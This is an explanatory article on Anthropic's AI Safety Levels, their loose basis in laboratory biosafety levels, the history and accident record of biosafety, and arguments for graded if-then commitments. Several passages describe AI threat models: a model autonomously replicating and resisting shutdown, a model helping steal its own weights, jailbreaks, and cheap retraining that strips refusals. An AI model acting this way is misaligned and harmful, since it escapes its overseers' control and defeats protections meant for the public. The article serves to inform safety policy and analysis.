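# Biosafety levels and other safety-engineering models behind AI safety levels

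## What is an AI safety level, and what was it modelled on?

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requires for AI models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic introduced the levels on 19 September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public policy for managing catastrophic risk. It modelled them loosely on biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4), the four sets of practices, equipment and building features that laboratories use when working with biological agents. In both systems, a higher number means stricter precautions. Anthropic pointed out several differences between the two systems on the day it published the policy.

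### Frontier models, weights and dangerous capabilities

The levels concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones appear. Today's models are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of connected nodes. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and anyone who copies them has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting those numbers using examples.

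Theft matters because a thief can remove much of what makes a released model safe. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can undo this with a little more training, as Holden Karnofsky notes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer that publishes its weights lets anyone do the same. Anthropic (2023) estimated in version 1.0 of its policy that removing the refusals would almost certainly cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* deals with how developers can protect weights from different kinds of attacker, and Anthropic consulted its researchers on the policy's security measures before the report was published.

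A capability is something a model can do, and how well it can do it under given conditions. Under these policies, a capability is dangerous when it could contribute to harm on a very large scale. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the testing organisation METR (then called ARC Evals), gives two examples. One is help with biological weapons. A person with enough biological expertise could probably already build such a weapon, and a model that walked novices through laboratory protocols would make that expertise widely available. The other is "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model gathers resources, copies itself and copes with new obstacles. Criminals or hostile states could use such a model as an unusually flexible computer worm, and with even a few human helpers it might be impractical to shut down.

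METR matched each danger with safeguards. For biological weapons, the developer must keep users from getting the model's help and keep anyone from stealing the weights. For self-replication, security must stop outside thieves and potentially the model itself. METR expected dangerous biological skills to arrive together with very useful ones, such as medical research. This is one reason it proposed conditions for using these models instead of banning them outright.

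All of this was a forecast in 2023, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or further development until it does. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment paper. Suppose a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer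 that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

Much of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability within a year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment. The second group thinks it will require little more than some testing. Testing is the weak point, since a model that seems to lack a capability may show it under different prompts, after further training or with extra tools. A commitment of this kind is therefore only as good as the developer's efforts to check whether its condition has been met.

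### The levels of September 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as devastation on a very large scale, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It then separated two kinds of risk. Containment risks come from merely possessing a model, which someone might steal or which might escape during internal use. Deployment risks come from people using it, including Anthropic's own staff. Each level therefore has two sets of safeguards: containment measures, which govern when the company may train or continue training a model, and deployment measures, which govern when anyone may use it.

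| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe, as with a language model from 2018 or a system that only plays chess | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger only, such as weapons information that a search engine would not turn up but that is too unreliable to use | Tests for ASL-3 warning signs during training; security against opportunistic attackers | Public model descriptions, rules on acceptable use, training to refuse harmful requests, tools to detect misuse, channels for reporting flaws, safety checks on partners |
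| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a world without language models, or low-level autonomous abilities | Security that makes theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; tests for ASL-4 warning signs; need-to-know limits on training methods | Controls on internal use, automated detection of misuse, a process for disclosing flaws, deadlines for responding to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards), expert attack testing of every form of access |
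| ASL-4 | Undefined; Anthropic promised a definition and warning signs before it trained any ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |
| ASL-5+ | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

The measures are cumulative, so those in the ASL-2 row also apply to an ASL-3 model. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought the other frontier language models of the time were likely at that level too. Anthropic promised to pause training, hold back the release, or both if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to meet the next level's requirements.

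ASL-3 carried the hard commitments. A model can reach that level and still be released, because the two decisions depend on different tests. To decide whether a model has reached ASL-3, testers measure what it knows and can do, even if its safety training hides this. They use the best methods they have to bring out its full ability, including further training at up to 1% of the original cost. Anthropic may release the model only if world-class experts, attacking it with its refusals and misuse filters on, fail to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. The experts must spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic.

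Anthropic listed five sample tasks for the autonomous abilities, each of which would take a human expert a few hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines on a network. A model that passed half the tasks would meet the threshold. The company called the tasks placeholders and was almost certain it would change them substantially.

A model's level could also go down. Anthropic measured misuse risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, so better defences against biological attack might one day return an ASL-3 model to ASL-2. But Anthropic did not let a developer excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a competitor's was just as dangerous, because that would start a "race to the bottom".

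Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined because it thought definitions written in 2023 would almost certainly not last. It committed to defining each level by the time its models reached the one below. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a major area such as cyberattacks, be able to replicate itself in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or greatly help a malicious AI programme that obtained its weights. Systems above ASL-4 might be able to survive concerted human resistance over the long term or fully automate scientific research. These guesses were not binding, and Anthropic warned that the final definitions would probably differ greatly from them. It later dropped its commitment to define each level in advance, and on 24 February 2026 it released version 3.0 of the policy, which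 GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a substantial update.

### What Anthropic borrowed, and what it said was different

Anthropic wrote in the policy that its AI safety levels "are modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards". It repeated this in its launch post and in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for policies of this kind. It said it had borrowed the general form, in which each level requires stricter safety, security and operating rules than the one before.

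The numbered levels come from laboratory biosafety, but the if-then commitments come from people who test AI models. In its launch post, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the wider framework of responsible scaling policies and said that this framework had inspired its approach. METR's outline of such a policy covers dangerous capabilities, protective measures, testing, pauses and accountability, but has no numbered levels.

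Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has claimed the levels as his own idea. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), delivered in the UK on 1 November 2023, he said that he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch "in addition to devising and proposing the ASL system". One of his co-founders spent half their time on it over the same period. Amodei was telling other companies that such policies need the close involvement of senior executives, which gave him a reason to stress his own part, but his statement is first-hand and came six weeks after the policy was published.

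His descriptions of the model are less careful than the policy's. At the summit he called the biosafety system "internationally recognized", where the policy cites American standards. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that "the analogy was to biosafety levels" and explained these as a scale of how dangerous various pathogens are. That is closer to a description of risk groups, which classify the pathogens themselves, whereas biosafety levels describe the precautions a laboratory takes. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic correctly said that "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, just as "BSL-N" does, and that calling a model "an ASL-3 model" is a convenient shorthand. But Anthropic already relied on the shorthand in its launch post, where it defined every level as a type of system, and the label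 has referred to both the hazard and the precautions ever since.

Anthropic also compared its policy to car and aircraft safety, but did not say that it had based any part of the policy on those industries' rules. In a paragraph of the launch post written "from a business perspective", Anthropic assures customers that the policy will not disrupt the products they use. It says they should see the policy as analogous to the pre-market testing and safety design of the car and aviation industries, where manufacturers try to demonstrate that a product is safe before they sell it. At the summit, Amodei instead contrasted AI with cars. He said AI is unlike most industries because nobody can predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, and asked his audience to imagine that each new car had some chance of "spontaneously sprouting a new (and dangerous) power", such as supersonic speed.

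The same difficulty explains the main difference from biosafety that Anthropic acknowledged in the policy. The highest biosafety levels cover specific dangerous pathogens that exist today, but the AI levels above the company's current models cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic conceded that the scheme would involve some "building the airplane while flying it", because the company would have to act on some parts of the policy before it could specify others. In the launch post, Anthropic also mentioned that the biosafety system is relatively stable, whereas the AI levels would almost certainly need rapid revision.

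Anthropic also expected to add levels beyond ASL-4, while biosafety levels stop at four. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticises this open-endedness. A scale with no top level and no firm definitions for its higher levels can keep changing, and it may suggest that safeguards can always keep pace with capabilities, which nobody has shown. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model addressed part of this objection, for as long as the company kept it. The promise did not address the possibility that a level would need safeguards no one knew how to build, except by requiring a pause.

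The evidence for other apparent connections is much weaker. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "Critical Capability Levels", but these similarities are not evidence that either company copied laboratory practice. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky groups both frameworks with Anthropic's policy because all three contain something like an if-then commitment, but the only biosafety model he quotes is Anthropic's. The launch post does not mention military alerts, although the numbered levels resemble DEFCON, the US military's five-step scale of defence readiness. Anthropic also described automated misuse detection as "defense in depth", meaning a further layer of protection in case the model's refusals fail. This is an established safety-engineering term, and Anthropic did not name any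 industry as its source.

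## How do biosafety levels work, and how well have they held?

The four biosafety levels run from BSL-1, for work with harmless bacteria, to BSL-4, for work with viruses such as Ebola. American scientists and officials developed the scale over about forty years. In 1984 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) set it out in a manual that is still the standard American reference. Few escapes into the wider community are known, but nobody has ever counted laboratory infections properly, and several of the best-documented accidents began in BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories.

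### From a glazed box to four levels

Beeckman and Rüdelsheim (2020), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, trace the idea of biological containment to a glazed tabletop box used by Robert Koch, the German physician who linked anthrax, tuberculosis and cholera to the microbes that cause them. Koch handled those microbes by reaching into the box through two openings fitted with oilcloth sleeves. By then, laboratory workers had already begun to fall ill from the organisms they grew.

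Much of modern American biosafety practice came out of weapons research. Arnold Wedum ran industrial health and safety at the US Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick from 1944 to 1969, and his work on evaluating and controlling infectious hazards became the foundation of the field, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual*. The weapons programme held annual safety conferences from 1955. Only its own laboratories could attend at first, but health agencies and biomedical institutes joined in the 1960s.

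From 1969, American laboratories also had a government booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, which sorted disease-causing organisms into numbered classes by how dangerous they were. It offered much less guidance on how to build the laboratory or run the work. It was also of little use for organisms that did not exist yet. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to create such organisms by using recombinant DNA techniques to join genetic material from unrelated species and grow the result in bacteria. Many of the people doing this were biochemists with less experience of dangerous microbes than microbiologists had.

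In 1974 a group of scientists called for a voluntary pause on some of these experiments. About 150 researchers then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead under containment matched to its estimated risk, whatever scale of risk people agreed on. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted protection to start strict and change as knowledge improved.

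The Asilomar scale classed work as minimal, low, moderate or high risk. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats, prompt disinfection and a ban on eating, drinking and smoking. High-risk work needed airlocks, showers on the way out and treatment of exhaust air and waste. The scientists emphasized biological barriers even more. These were host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and DNA carriers that could not spread to other hosts. The scientists expected these barriers to improve safety by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers test the weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

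They also named experiments that should not yet be done under any available containment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products. The pause therefore continued for this small class of work while the rest resumed.

NIH turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in June 1976 and made them stricter, as the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* records. The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. The National Library of Medicine describes P1 as a laboratory with standard equipment and no special containment technology, and P4 as one designed for potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens, where researchers wore protective equipment such as full-body suits. NIH graded biological containment separately, so an experiment had to satisfy both scales.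 NIH began to loosen the rules within a few years, as the feared organisms did not appear.

The 1984 manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), extended graded containment to work with all infectious agents, including those that were not genetically modified. American laboratories got the names BSL-1 to BSL-4 from it. The World Health Organization (WHO) had published the first edition of its laboratory manual in 1983.

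### What each level requires

The table follows a summary of the BMBL's sixth edition in the University of Montana's *Biosafety Principles*, with a few familiar organisms added as examples. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

| Level | Agents | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Standard good technique | Lab coats; eye and face protection as needed | Doors, a sink for handwashing, a bench, screens on windows |
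| BSL-2 | Agents of human disease that pose a moderate hazard, such as Epstein-Barr virus | Limited access; medical services for staff; a safety cabinet for anything that may splash or create an aerosol | Safety cabinets for those procedures; respirators as needed | Self-closing doors, a sink near the exit, an autoclave (a pressurised steam steriliser) |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Access only for people who need it; a cabinet for all work with infectious material; double containers for live material leaving the room | Solid-front gowns or coveralls, sometimes two pairs of gloves, respirators as needed | Two consecutive self-closing doors, sealed windows, ducted air that flows into the laboratory |
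| BSL-4 | Exotic agents that are often fatal, spread by aerosol and have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus; also related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of containment and life support, decontamination of all waste | Cabinets for all work with live agents; full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlock, sealed inner shell, dedicated ventilation that recirculates nothing, a pass-through autoclave with two doors |

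Much of the protection comes from the safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it before releasing it. Biosafety officers call it a primary barrier because it stands between the microbe and the worker. The room, with its doors and airflow, is a secondary barrier that protects everyone outside. At BSL-3, the ventilation system keeps the room at lower pressure than the corridor, so air flows inward when someone opens a door.

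Air matters this much because most laboratory infections have no obvious cause. A worker usually notices a needle stick, a splash or an animal bite, but can't see infectious droplets from a leaking centrifuge tube. Stony Brook University tells its staff that such aerosols are suspected of causing up to 80% of reported laboratory infections.

Risk groups, which classify the organisms themselves, also run from 1 to 4. NIH places an agent in Risk Group 1 if it does not cause disease in healthy adults, and in Risk Group 2 if the disease it causes is rarely serious and a treatment or preventive measure is often available. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment may exist. Risk Group 4 agents cause disease that usually has no treatment, and they endanger the whole community.

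An agent's risk group number often matches the biosafety level used to handle it, which is why people confuse the two. The University of Montana's general rule is to work at the level of the highest risk group in the room, so a bench with *E. coli*, Epstein-Barr virus and tuberculosis bacteria needs BSL-3. *Risk Groups*, from the US health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), gives HIV as an exception, a Risk Group 3 agent that a laboratory may correctly decide to handle at BSL-2. HIV infects laboratory workers mainly through needles, cuts and splashes, so BSL-3 ventilation adds little protection in routine work.

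### How a laboratory chooses its level

The choice depends on a risk assessment, which the laboratory does before work begins and repeats whenever a procedure changes. Stony Brook divides the assessment into six steps.

Staff first assess the agent by looking up its risk group and asking how it spreads, how few organisms can start an infection, which hosts it infects and whether anyone has changed its genes.

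Next they assess the procedure. Needles, live animals, large volumes and anything that makes an aerosol all raise the risk. A worker has little chance of exposure to *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* in a sealed culture tube. The chance is vastly greater if the worker spins the same culture into a dense pellet and breaks it up with sound waves, according to *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*. The risk group is the same in both cases because the organism is the same.

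The laboratory picks a biosafety level and any extra precautions only at the third step. For instance, it may work at BSL-2 but require respirators for one task. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels* describes this as a decision for each experimental protocol, with many possible combinations of equipment, practice and design.

The fourth step is review by a biosafety professional, a specialist in the subject and the institutional biosafety committee, all from outside the project. NIH introduced these committees in its 1976 guidelines and requires each to have at least five members, including two who represent the local community and have no other tie to the institution. Most committees also review dangerous biological work beyond the recombinant DNA research that NIH requires them to review, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

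The laboratory head then checks whether the staff can do the work safely and whether the equipment is in order. A new student may know the written procedure and still be unable to recognise a spill or respond to one. The last step is to keep reviewing the assessment and updating manuals and procedures as the work changes.

CDC and NIH put risk assessment above the levels themselves. In the foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the editors call risk assessment based on the protocol the manual's core principle, because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. This approach lets competent and careless laboratories alike use their own judgement, and two laboratories doing identical work may end up at different levels.

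### One virus at two levels

The COVID-19 pandemic required using the method on a large scale. By its properties alone, SARS-CoV-2 seemed to call for BSL-3, because it spread through the air, could kill, and in early 2020 had no vaccine or proven treatment. The European Union placed it in Risk Group 3 in June 2020. But most hospital laboratories have no BSL-3 rooms, and requiring one for every sample would have made mass testing impossible.

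CDC and WHO considered what laboratories would do with the virus. In a standard diagnostic test, a technician treats a swab sample with chemicals that break the virus apart, then copies fragments of its genetic material until a machine can detect them. The technician doesn't grow the virus, and the main exposure risk comes early, when they open the tube and handle a sample that may still be infectious. Both agencies accepted BSL-2 facilities for this work, with a safety cabinet or similar protection for steps that could create an aerosol.

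Culturing the virus is riskier than testing swabs for it. The researcher grows the virus in living cells, which produces far more of it, at a far higher concentration, than a swab contains. A spill that would be minor in a testing laboratory could then expose everyone in the room. CDC and WHO called for BSL-3 for culture, and the EU wrote the same division between testing and culture into its worker-safety rules. The virus therefore had two levels at once, sometimes in the same building.

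### Infections and accidents

In the classic survey of laboratory infections, published in 1976, the American microbiologist Robert Pike reported 3,921 cases, including 2,370 bacterial and 1,049 viral infections. About 4.4% of the people died, and more than half of the cases came from research laboratories, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. The survey predates the BSL system and appeared in the same year as the first NIH guidelines, so its figures reflect laboratory conditions before graded containment became standard.

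Later counts are lower. Lynn Harding and Karen Byers searched the literature for the two decades after 1979 and found 1,267 infections with symptoms and 22 deaths. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, covering 2000 to 2021, found 309 infected people and eight deaths, plus 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped from a laboratory. Better cabinets, vaccines and training probably helped, but the counts don't establish a steady improvement, because the researchers used different methods and all depended heavily on what laboratories chose to report or publish. Mild infections may never be recorded. Nobody knows how many people were at risk in each period, so infection rates can't be calculated.

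Individual accidents are more informative about what fails. The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, and within a year the virus had infected laboratory workers in three places. In Singapore, a graduate student caught it while working on West Nile virus in a BSL-3 laboratory. Investigators found that SARS coronavirus had contaminated the West Nile samples and judged the laboratory's safety standards inadequate. In December 2003, a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in a BSL-4 laboratory after breaking procedure to clean up spilled waste. He attended a conference in Singapore before he fell ill, and dozens of his contacts had to quarantine. Neither man is known to have infected anyone else.

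The 2004 Beijing accident did lead to an outbreak. Two researchers at China's national virology institute fell ill, although neither worked with live SARS virus. Colleagues had treated a batch of the virus to kill it, then moved it from a high-containment room to an ordinary laboratory without properly checking that the treatment had worked. Nine people caught the disease, and one of them, the mother of an infected researcher, died.

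In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The strain was one used at a nearby site shared by a government-funded animal health institute and the vaccine company Merial, both of which worked with the virus. Britain then placed the virus in its strictest category for animal pathogens. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably entered the site's wastewater, leaked from old and damaged pipes, and been carried off the site in mud on construction vehicles. Investigators also found confusion over who was responsible for maintaining the pipes.

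CDC, co-publisher of the BMBL, had its own accident in June 2014. Staff in a BSL-3 laboratory in Atlanta prepared samples of anthrax bacteria for colleagues who were testing a new way to identify microbes. They used a chemical treatment that did not reliably kill anthrax spores, checked for growth after 24 hours, saw none and sent the samples to laboratories at lower biosafety levels. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. CDC initially estimated that about 75 staff might have been exposed. None fell ill. In its own investigation, the agency mainly blamed the lack of a written study plan reviewed by senior scientists, which is the fourth step of the risk assessment. The team had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked.

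The rooms in Beijing and Atlanta worked as designed. The mistake was declaring samples inactivated, which meant they no longer required a high biosafety level. Safety then depended on a treatment and a test that nobody had checked well enough. The sixth edition of the BMBL, published in 2020, has a new appendix on inactivation and how to verify it.

The largest known accident of recent years happened in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China. The factory used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the surrounding district. More than 10,000 people tested positive for brucellosis, a disease that causes recurring fever and joint pain. A survey limited to laboratory staff would miss almost all of them. It is still unresolved whether SARS-CoV-2 first reached people through a laboratory accident in Wuhan, so the pandemic can't be counted as evidence for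 or against the biosafety system.

### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

The third edition of WHO's biosafety manual, published in 2004, paired four risk groups with four biosafety levels. The fourth edition, published in December 2020, is no longer organised around them. Every laboratory now starts from "core requirements", such as good technique, trained staff and safe waste disposal. If a risk assessment shows that these are not enough, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" chosen for the particular danger. A third category, "maximum containment measures", applies to the small amount of work that would previously have been done in a BSL-4 laboratory.

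WHO had two main reasons. First, many people had come to believe that an agent's risk group determined the laboratory's level, so they skipped assessing the procedures. Second, this belief could waste money. A country might build a BSL-3 laboratory for work that needed only a cabinet and good training, then struggle to pay for the ventilation, spare parts and engineers. WHO considered human error and poor technique more common causes of laboratory infection than missing engineering, so spending on unnecessary engineering could leave the larger risk in place.

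*An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework* also argues that tying levels rigidly to risk groups wastes resources on some work and leaves staff under-protected in other work. Genetic engineering makes the problem worse. Researchers often deliver genes into cells with lentiviral vectors, which are viruses related to HIV that can no longer reproduce, and the parent virus's risk group is a poor guide to handling them.

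ISO 35001, a 2019 standard for managing biological risk, had already done without biosafety levels. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim compared the main international reference documents and found that it uses no risk groups and specifies required results instead of listing equipment. The older American and WHO documents prescribed containment measures in detail.

Fixed levels have practical advantages, however. An architect can design to them, an inspector can check them, and a visiting scientist already knows roughly what "BSL-3" means. Running a risk-based system takes more expertise, and the laboratories with the least money for ventilation may also have the fewest biosafety specialists. This may be one reason the BMBL, whose sixth edition also came out in 2020, puts risk assessment first but keeps all four levels.

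### Who has to follow the rules

CDC and NIH describe the BMBL, which sets out the US biosafety levels, as advisory. They say they do not intend it as a regulation, but acknowledge that some people use it as one. An employer or funder can make it compulsory by contract.

The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA are stronger, but they are enforced through funding. The original version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Compliance is still a condition of NIH funding, so a private company that takes no NIH money can generally ignore the guidelines unless another rule applies. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had such a rule since 1977, when the city made the guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work within its limits. Federal law separately controls a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, largely to prevent theft or misuse.

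Other places rely more on legislation, so a precaution that is advice in one country can be a legal duty in another. EU directives on worker protection and genetically modified microbes require member states to put containment rules into national law. Canada licenses laboratories that work with human pathogens and makes its national biosafety standard a condition of the licence. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim found that governments often build their laws from the international guidance, either by adapting its concepts or by requiring compliance with it.

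NIH is now trying to widen its part of the American system. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, proposes a policy to replace the agency's guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA. The draft covers laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves unmodified human pathogens, genetically modified organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease). The current guidelines can exclude work with a natural pathogen because its genes have not been altered.

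The draft policy would still bind only institutions that take NIH money, but they would have to apply it to all the research it covers, whoever funds that research. CITI Program (2026), which trains research staff, calls this requirement one of the most consequential parts of the proposal. NIH also asked for ideas on encouraging laboratories outside these institutions to comply voluntarily.

Oversight would have three tiers. Some of the riskiest or least understood work, including certain research on new agents that have no risk group yet, would need approval from both NIH and the local biosafety committee. Most other research would go to the full committee. One member or a small group could approve lower-risk projects on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid. Requests to lower containment would be split in a similar way, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026).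 NIH currently has to approve all of these requests. Under the draft, it would decide only first-time requests for agents in Risk Groups 3 and 4, and local committees would handle the rest.

The draft would require institutions to tell NIH about any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, normally within 24 hours for serious ones, and to send a full report within 30 days. At BSL-2, where institutions must now report overt exposures immediately, they would not have to report many minor incidents to NIH. But they would have to post every report on a public website, including those they did not send to NIH. The draft also proposes a national centre to collect data on accidents and near misses, with confidential reporting and a promise not to punish institutions for what they volunteer, unless the incident caused an infection or a release. These data would begin to fill the gap that has made every survey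 since Pike's hard to interpret.

The draft leaves the BMBL in place, and NIH has not settled how the two scales should fit together. It asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether it should rely on biosafety levels instead. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes an earlier White House policy in a related area. That policy, from July, replaced oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on the possible consequences of the research. Comments on the NIH draft closed on 19 October 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

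## Why use graded levels instead of a single line?

Anthropic and METR wanted developers to keep building useful models as long as their protections kept up with them, so they proposed safeguards that tighten in steps. Two of the people who promoted this compromise in 2023, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, thought an enforced worldwide halt to building more capable models would be safer but unlikely to happen.

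### Safeguards that rise with the danger

Safeguards cost money and make models less useful. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons will also stop some legitimate biologists, and someone has to handle their complaints and exemption requests. In a later version of its policy, Anthropic estimated that the ASL-3 security standard would occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. Such burdens are hard to justify for a program that only plays chess, but easier to justify when a failure could kill people. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses the word "proportional" for this principle.

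This reasoning alone would justify only two levels, one ordinary and one strict. The case for more levels depends on who might attack. ASL-3 security mainly had to stop criminals and terrorists. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would require making theft prohibitively difficult even for a state with help from many employees and from the model itself. A developer with only one line would have to demand that much security for every model with a dangerous skill, or accept the weaker standard for all of them.

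Matching safeguards to danger also requires knowing how dangerous a model is. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, in response to uncertainty about the danger rather than a measurement of it.

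### A reason to build the next safeguard

A developer that must meet a standard before it can scale further has a commercial reason to meet it. Anthropic made this argument when it launched the policy, and hoped that rival companies would compete on safety. METR also expected a planning benefit, because a developer has to decide which protections it will need first. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Anthropic later said its security, misuse and testing teams had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

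Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the next rewrite of its policy, gave his own account of the original goals in February 2026, listing this pressure on developers first. He wrote that it did not require ironclad promises, because companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety.

Karnofsky's main example is the resistance of Anthropic's models to jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have achieved this without something very similar to the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public target gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. He also suspects that the drive to protect model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work. This is an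 insider's judgement about one company, but he is specific about what changed and acknowledges the drawbacks.

The incentive is flawed, however, because a developer can keep scaling without the safeguard if it decides that its model has not reached the threshold. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to reach that conclusion as Anthropic approached the higher levels, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

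Anthropic also argued for stopping at thresholds because it could use the best models from one level to develop safeguards for the next. In 2023 it was already using an AI classifier to spot harmful requests. Its goals for 2026 included largely automated attack testing that would outdo the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. But a model that speeds up safety research may also speed up other AI research, and Anthropic's early guesses about ASL-4 included a model that could do this. This help is most useful if the developer holds back further scaling while it builds the safeguards.

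### Agreement before the danger arrives

In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky hoped if-then commitments would attract a coalition of people with different views of AI risk. Some thought catastrophic risks were far-fetched. Others thought safety research would keep up, or that the risks were small and the United States should worry more about staying ahead. He thought all of them could support a pause under stated conditions and revise those conditions later.

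Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have, so it is easier to get them to accept strict rules for models that do not exist yet. This also makes their agreement less informative, because they give up little by signing and may change their minds when they have to give up actual gains. *Retroactive if-then commitments* raises this objection by imagining conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people. It argues that models have since met or nearly met those conditions, so companies should pause as if they had promised to.

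Karnofsky's other two goals depended on agreement outside Anthropic. He wanted companies to try out practices that governments could later require, which had some success. Anthropic points to rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. He also wanted a shared understanding of whether models were becoming dangerous, but Anthropic's own assessment is that this largely failed. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. However, it was unsure whether models had crossed one, which weakened its case.

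Karnofsky also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, which is hard to reconcile with how the policies read in 2023. Anthropic committed in bold type to pause if its safeguards fell behind, with an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. METR was less strict in its guidance, suggesting that a developer might continue if other companies' scaling posed unacceptable risks, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

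Later comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* note that Karnofsky's account conflicts with Anthropic's original wording. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. He can say first-hand what he and METR were trying to do, but he also led the rewrite that removed the implied promise, and he disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president. His account is better evidence of his intentions than of what the company had promised.

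### Iterative commitments

Anthropic promised to define each level by the time its models reached the one below, an approach it called "iterative commitments." That way, there would always be rules for the next model, and nobody would have to guess at safeguards for systems several generations away.

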